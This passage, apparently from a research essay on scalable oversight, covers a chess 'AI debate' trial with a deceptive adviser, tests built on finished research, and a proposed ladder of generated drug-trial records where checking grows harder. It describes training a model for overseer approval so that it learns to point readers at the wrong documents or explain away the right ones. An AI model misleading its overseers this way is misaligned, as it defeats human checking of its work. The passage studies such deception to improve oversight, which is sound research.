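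Judging single moves avoids some of this noise. In *AI debate*, the organizer played two AI advisers who recommended different moves in the same position. One participant questioned both and trusted the deceptive one with 75 percent confidence. The engine rated the honest adviser's move at +2, roughly a two-pawn advantage, and the deceiver's at −2. It rated two moves the participant had considered independently at 0, so playing either of them would have been better than trusting the deceiver.

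These are anecdotes, but a larger experiment would need only about 200 judgments to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing players who pick the better move 60 percent of the time from players who guess. A more basic limitation is that a chess move has an exact value that nobody disputes once the engine has found it. A player who can't follow five moves of analysis lacks calculating power, but more calculation might not reveal the error of a referee who accepts a poor measure of honesty.

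### Research that finished after the training data

Bowkis and colleagues propose a test on finished research in which the overseer and the model get the question and perhaps the early notes and code, but not the result. In one version, teams of non-experts use AI agents to work on the question, and the experimenter varies how the teams are organized and how they review the agents' work. The experimenter can use more finished research if the model is older, because its training data ends earlier.

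The proposal comes without results. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI also gave agents questions that people had already answered, and the agents didn't know the answers, but these trials tested the agents' research. A test of oversight would also have to score someone judging that research.

Such a test can quickly become invalid, as Epoch found when a newer model had probably already trained on the answer. Web access can invalidate it even sooner.

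A finished project may also have reached the wrong conclusion. If 10 percent of the recorded answers are false, a perfect overseer would score only 90 percent, while one that made the same mistakes as the original researchers could score 100 percent. The test would reward the shared errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, unless the experimenter used only results that others had replicated.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This applies Leike's method to a whole body of research. The hidden errors could include some that are visible only by comparing several papers, a kind that none of the experiments above tested.

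### A ladder that raises the cost of checking

Nobody appears to have published a series of tasks in which checking gets harder while solving stays equally hard. The rough proposal below combines parts of these designs.

For each fictitious drug trial, a program generates 40 documents of records in which patients who took the drug always appear to recover faster. The improvement is real in half of the trials and comes from faulty instruments in the other half. A reader can discover the faults only by combining four documents: a delivery log of the instruments sent to each ward, a service record of the faulty ones, a staff schedule showing when each ward used them, and a list of the patients who were there. When the improvement is real, the same four documents show that the instruments worked. The experimenter always knows the answer because the program selects the kind of trial before generating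 the records.

The overseer receives the records and a report claiming that the improvement is real, and has 30 minutes to accept or reject the report. The rungs differ only in how many of the four decisive documents the experimenter points out.

| Decisive documents pointed out | Possible sets of four that remain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 2 | 703 |
| 1 | 9,139 |
| 0 | 91,390 |

The records are the same on every rung, so the effort S needed to solve the problem without help is also the same. The effort V needed to check an answer rises until, on the last rung, the overseer has to solve the problem from scratch, which by Kosoy's argument is the most V can be. The table gives only the order of the rungs, because nobody would search by trying every set. To measure V, the experimenter could give skilled readers unlimited time and record how long they need to be right 90 percent of the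 time. The most informative rungs would be those where readers need more than the 30 minutes the overseer gets.

The experimenter would keep the time limit, record length and share of false claims fixed, and randomly assign overseers to work alone, with a critic or with a debate. The program writes both kinds of trial in the same way, so overseers have no edited text to recognize.

The score should compare how often overseers accept true and false reports. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a similar measure, called the agent score difference, for how much an oversight method favors telling the truth over deceiving. Distinguishing a false-accept rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent would take about 300 judgments of false reports for each method on each rung. With an equal number of true reports, testing three methods on five rungs would take 9,000 judgments,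 or up to 4,500 hours of reading. A first study could test two methods on two rungs, which would take up to 1,200 hours.

The next stage would train a model against the overseer, following Kenton and colleagues. The model would write the reports and choose which documents to point out, and it would be rewarded only for the overseer's approval. It could learn to direct attention to the wrong documents or to explain away the right ones. People can't read enough reports to train a model this way, so a weaker AI judge would replace them. The experimenter would keep the true answers out of training and track the judge's false-accept rate on every rung. People would then judge samples from the beginning, middle and end of training, because Carro and colleagues' results suggest that people may respond differently from the AI judge.

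If false accepts rose faster on the higher rungs, training would be doing more damage where answers are harder to check. The trials could show whether a critic or debate prevents this, which a factoring ladder can't show because its answers are easy to check on every rung. The experimenter could also train a judge on the low rungs, where people can label answers reliably, and test it on the high ones.

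The proposal's main weakness is that anyone who finds the four documents will agree about what they mean, whereas experts can read the same safety evaluation and disagree about whether it measures the right thing. A program also plants only the types of error its author thought of. To find out how much these limits matter, the experimenter could test the same oversight methods on finished research that others have replicated. If critics help more than debate on the drug trials but less on the real research, the ladder is probably measuring how well people search through documents.
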